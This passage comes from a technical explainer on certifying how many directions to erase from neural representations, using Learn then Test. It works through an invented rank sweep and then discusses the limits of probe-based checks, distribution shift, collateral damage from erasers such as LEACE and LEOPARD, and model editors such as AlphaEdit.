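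The measured values at ranks 4, 8 and 16 all meet both tolerances, and rank 16 has the lowest probe accuracy. With δ = 10% and six levels, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.1/6, or about 0.017. Only rank 8 has both p-values below this threshold, so the analyst chooses rank 8.

The task p-value at rank 8 comes from 56 answers that became wrong and 40 that became right. Hoeffding's formula doesn't account for how few answers changed, so it would give a p-value of 0.87, and an analyst using it could not certify any rank. The choice of test can matter as much as the amount of data.

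The analyst then tests rank 8 on the third part of the data, another 2,000 inputs. A retrained probe scores 51.9%, and task performance falls by 1.1 points. A larger network not used in the selection scores 52.6%, with a 95% interval from 50.4% to 54.8%. Both scores are within the tolerance, so the analyst adopts rank 8.

### What the measurements can miss

A level chosen against one probe may fail against a stronger one. For gender in the biographies, a sweep scored with linear probes would stop at one direction, but Saillenfest and Lemberger's neural-network probe still identified gender 98.6% of the time after LEACE. Keeping a stronger type of probe for the final test can reveal this problem, though no finite set of probes can rule it out.

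The chosen level may also stop working when the data change. In Tello Ayala and colleagues' skin-image test, the remaining activations improved predictions on one collection and made them worse on another. The best check is to hold out a whole hospital, website or collection. Users of a model editor should also test a cut-off over as many edits as the model will receive, because AlphaEdit worked much less well after 10,000 edits than after 2,000.

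The chosen benchmarks can miss collateral damage entirely. For example, Sondej and colleagues' relaxed limit on changes to Wikipedia predictions did not prevent a fall in MMLU. General measures of damage can also disagree. On GloVe word vectors, Saillenfest and Lemberger used LEOPARD alone to remove 225 of 300 directions, and the version that starts with LEACE to remove 175. Each word kept about three quarters of its nearest neighbours in both cases, but the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.45 with LEOPARD alone and to 0.64 with the LEACE version.

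Learn then Test sometimes returns no level because none can be shown to meet the tolerances. The cause may be too little data, in which case collecting more could solve the problem. In the invented sweep, for example, rank 8 would fail both tests if the percentages were the same but there were only 500 inputs.

In other cases the eraser is inadequate. Saillenfest and Lemberger tried to remove signs of African-American or Standard American English from 300-dimensional vectors for tweets. Even after they removed 285 directions, a probe identified the dialect 57% of the time, so a limit of 55% would have ruled out every rank they tried. Two nonlinear erasers reduced the probe's accuracy to 53.7% and did less damage to sentiment prediction, so changing the method would help more than trying more ranks. The user could also loosen a tolerance after seeing the results, but the original guarantee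 would not cover the new tolerance, which would have to be confirmed on new data.
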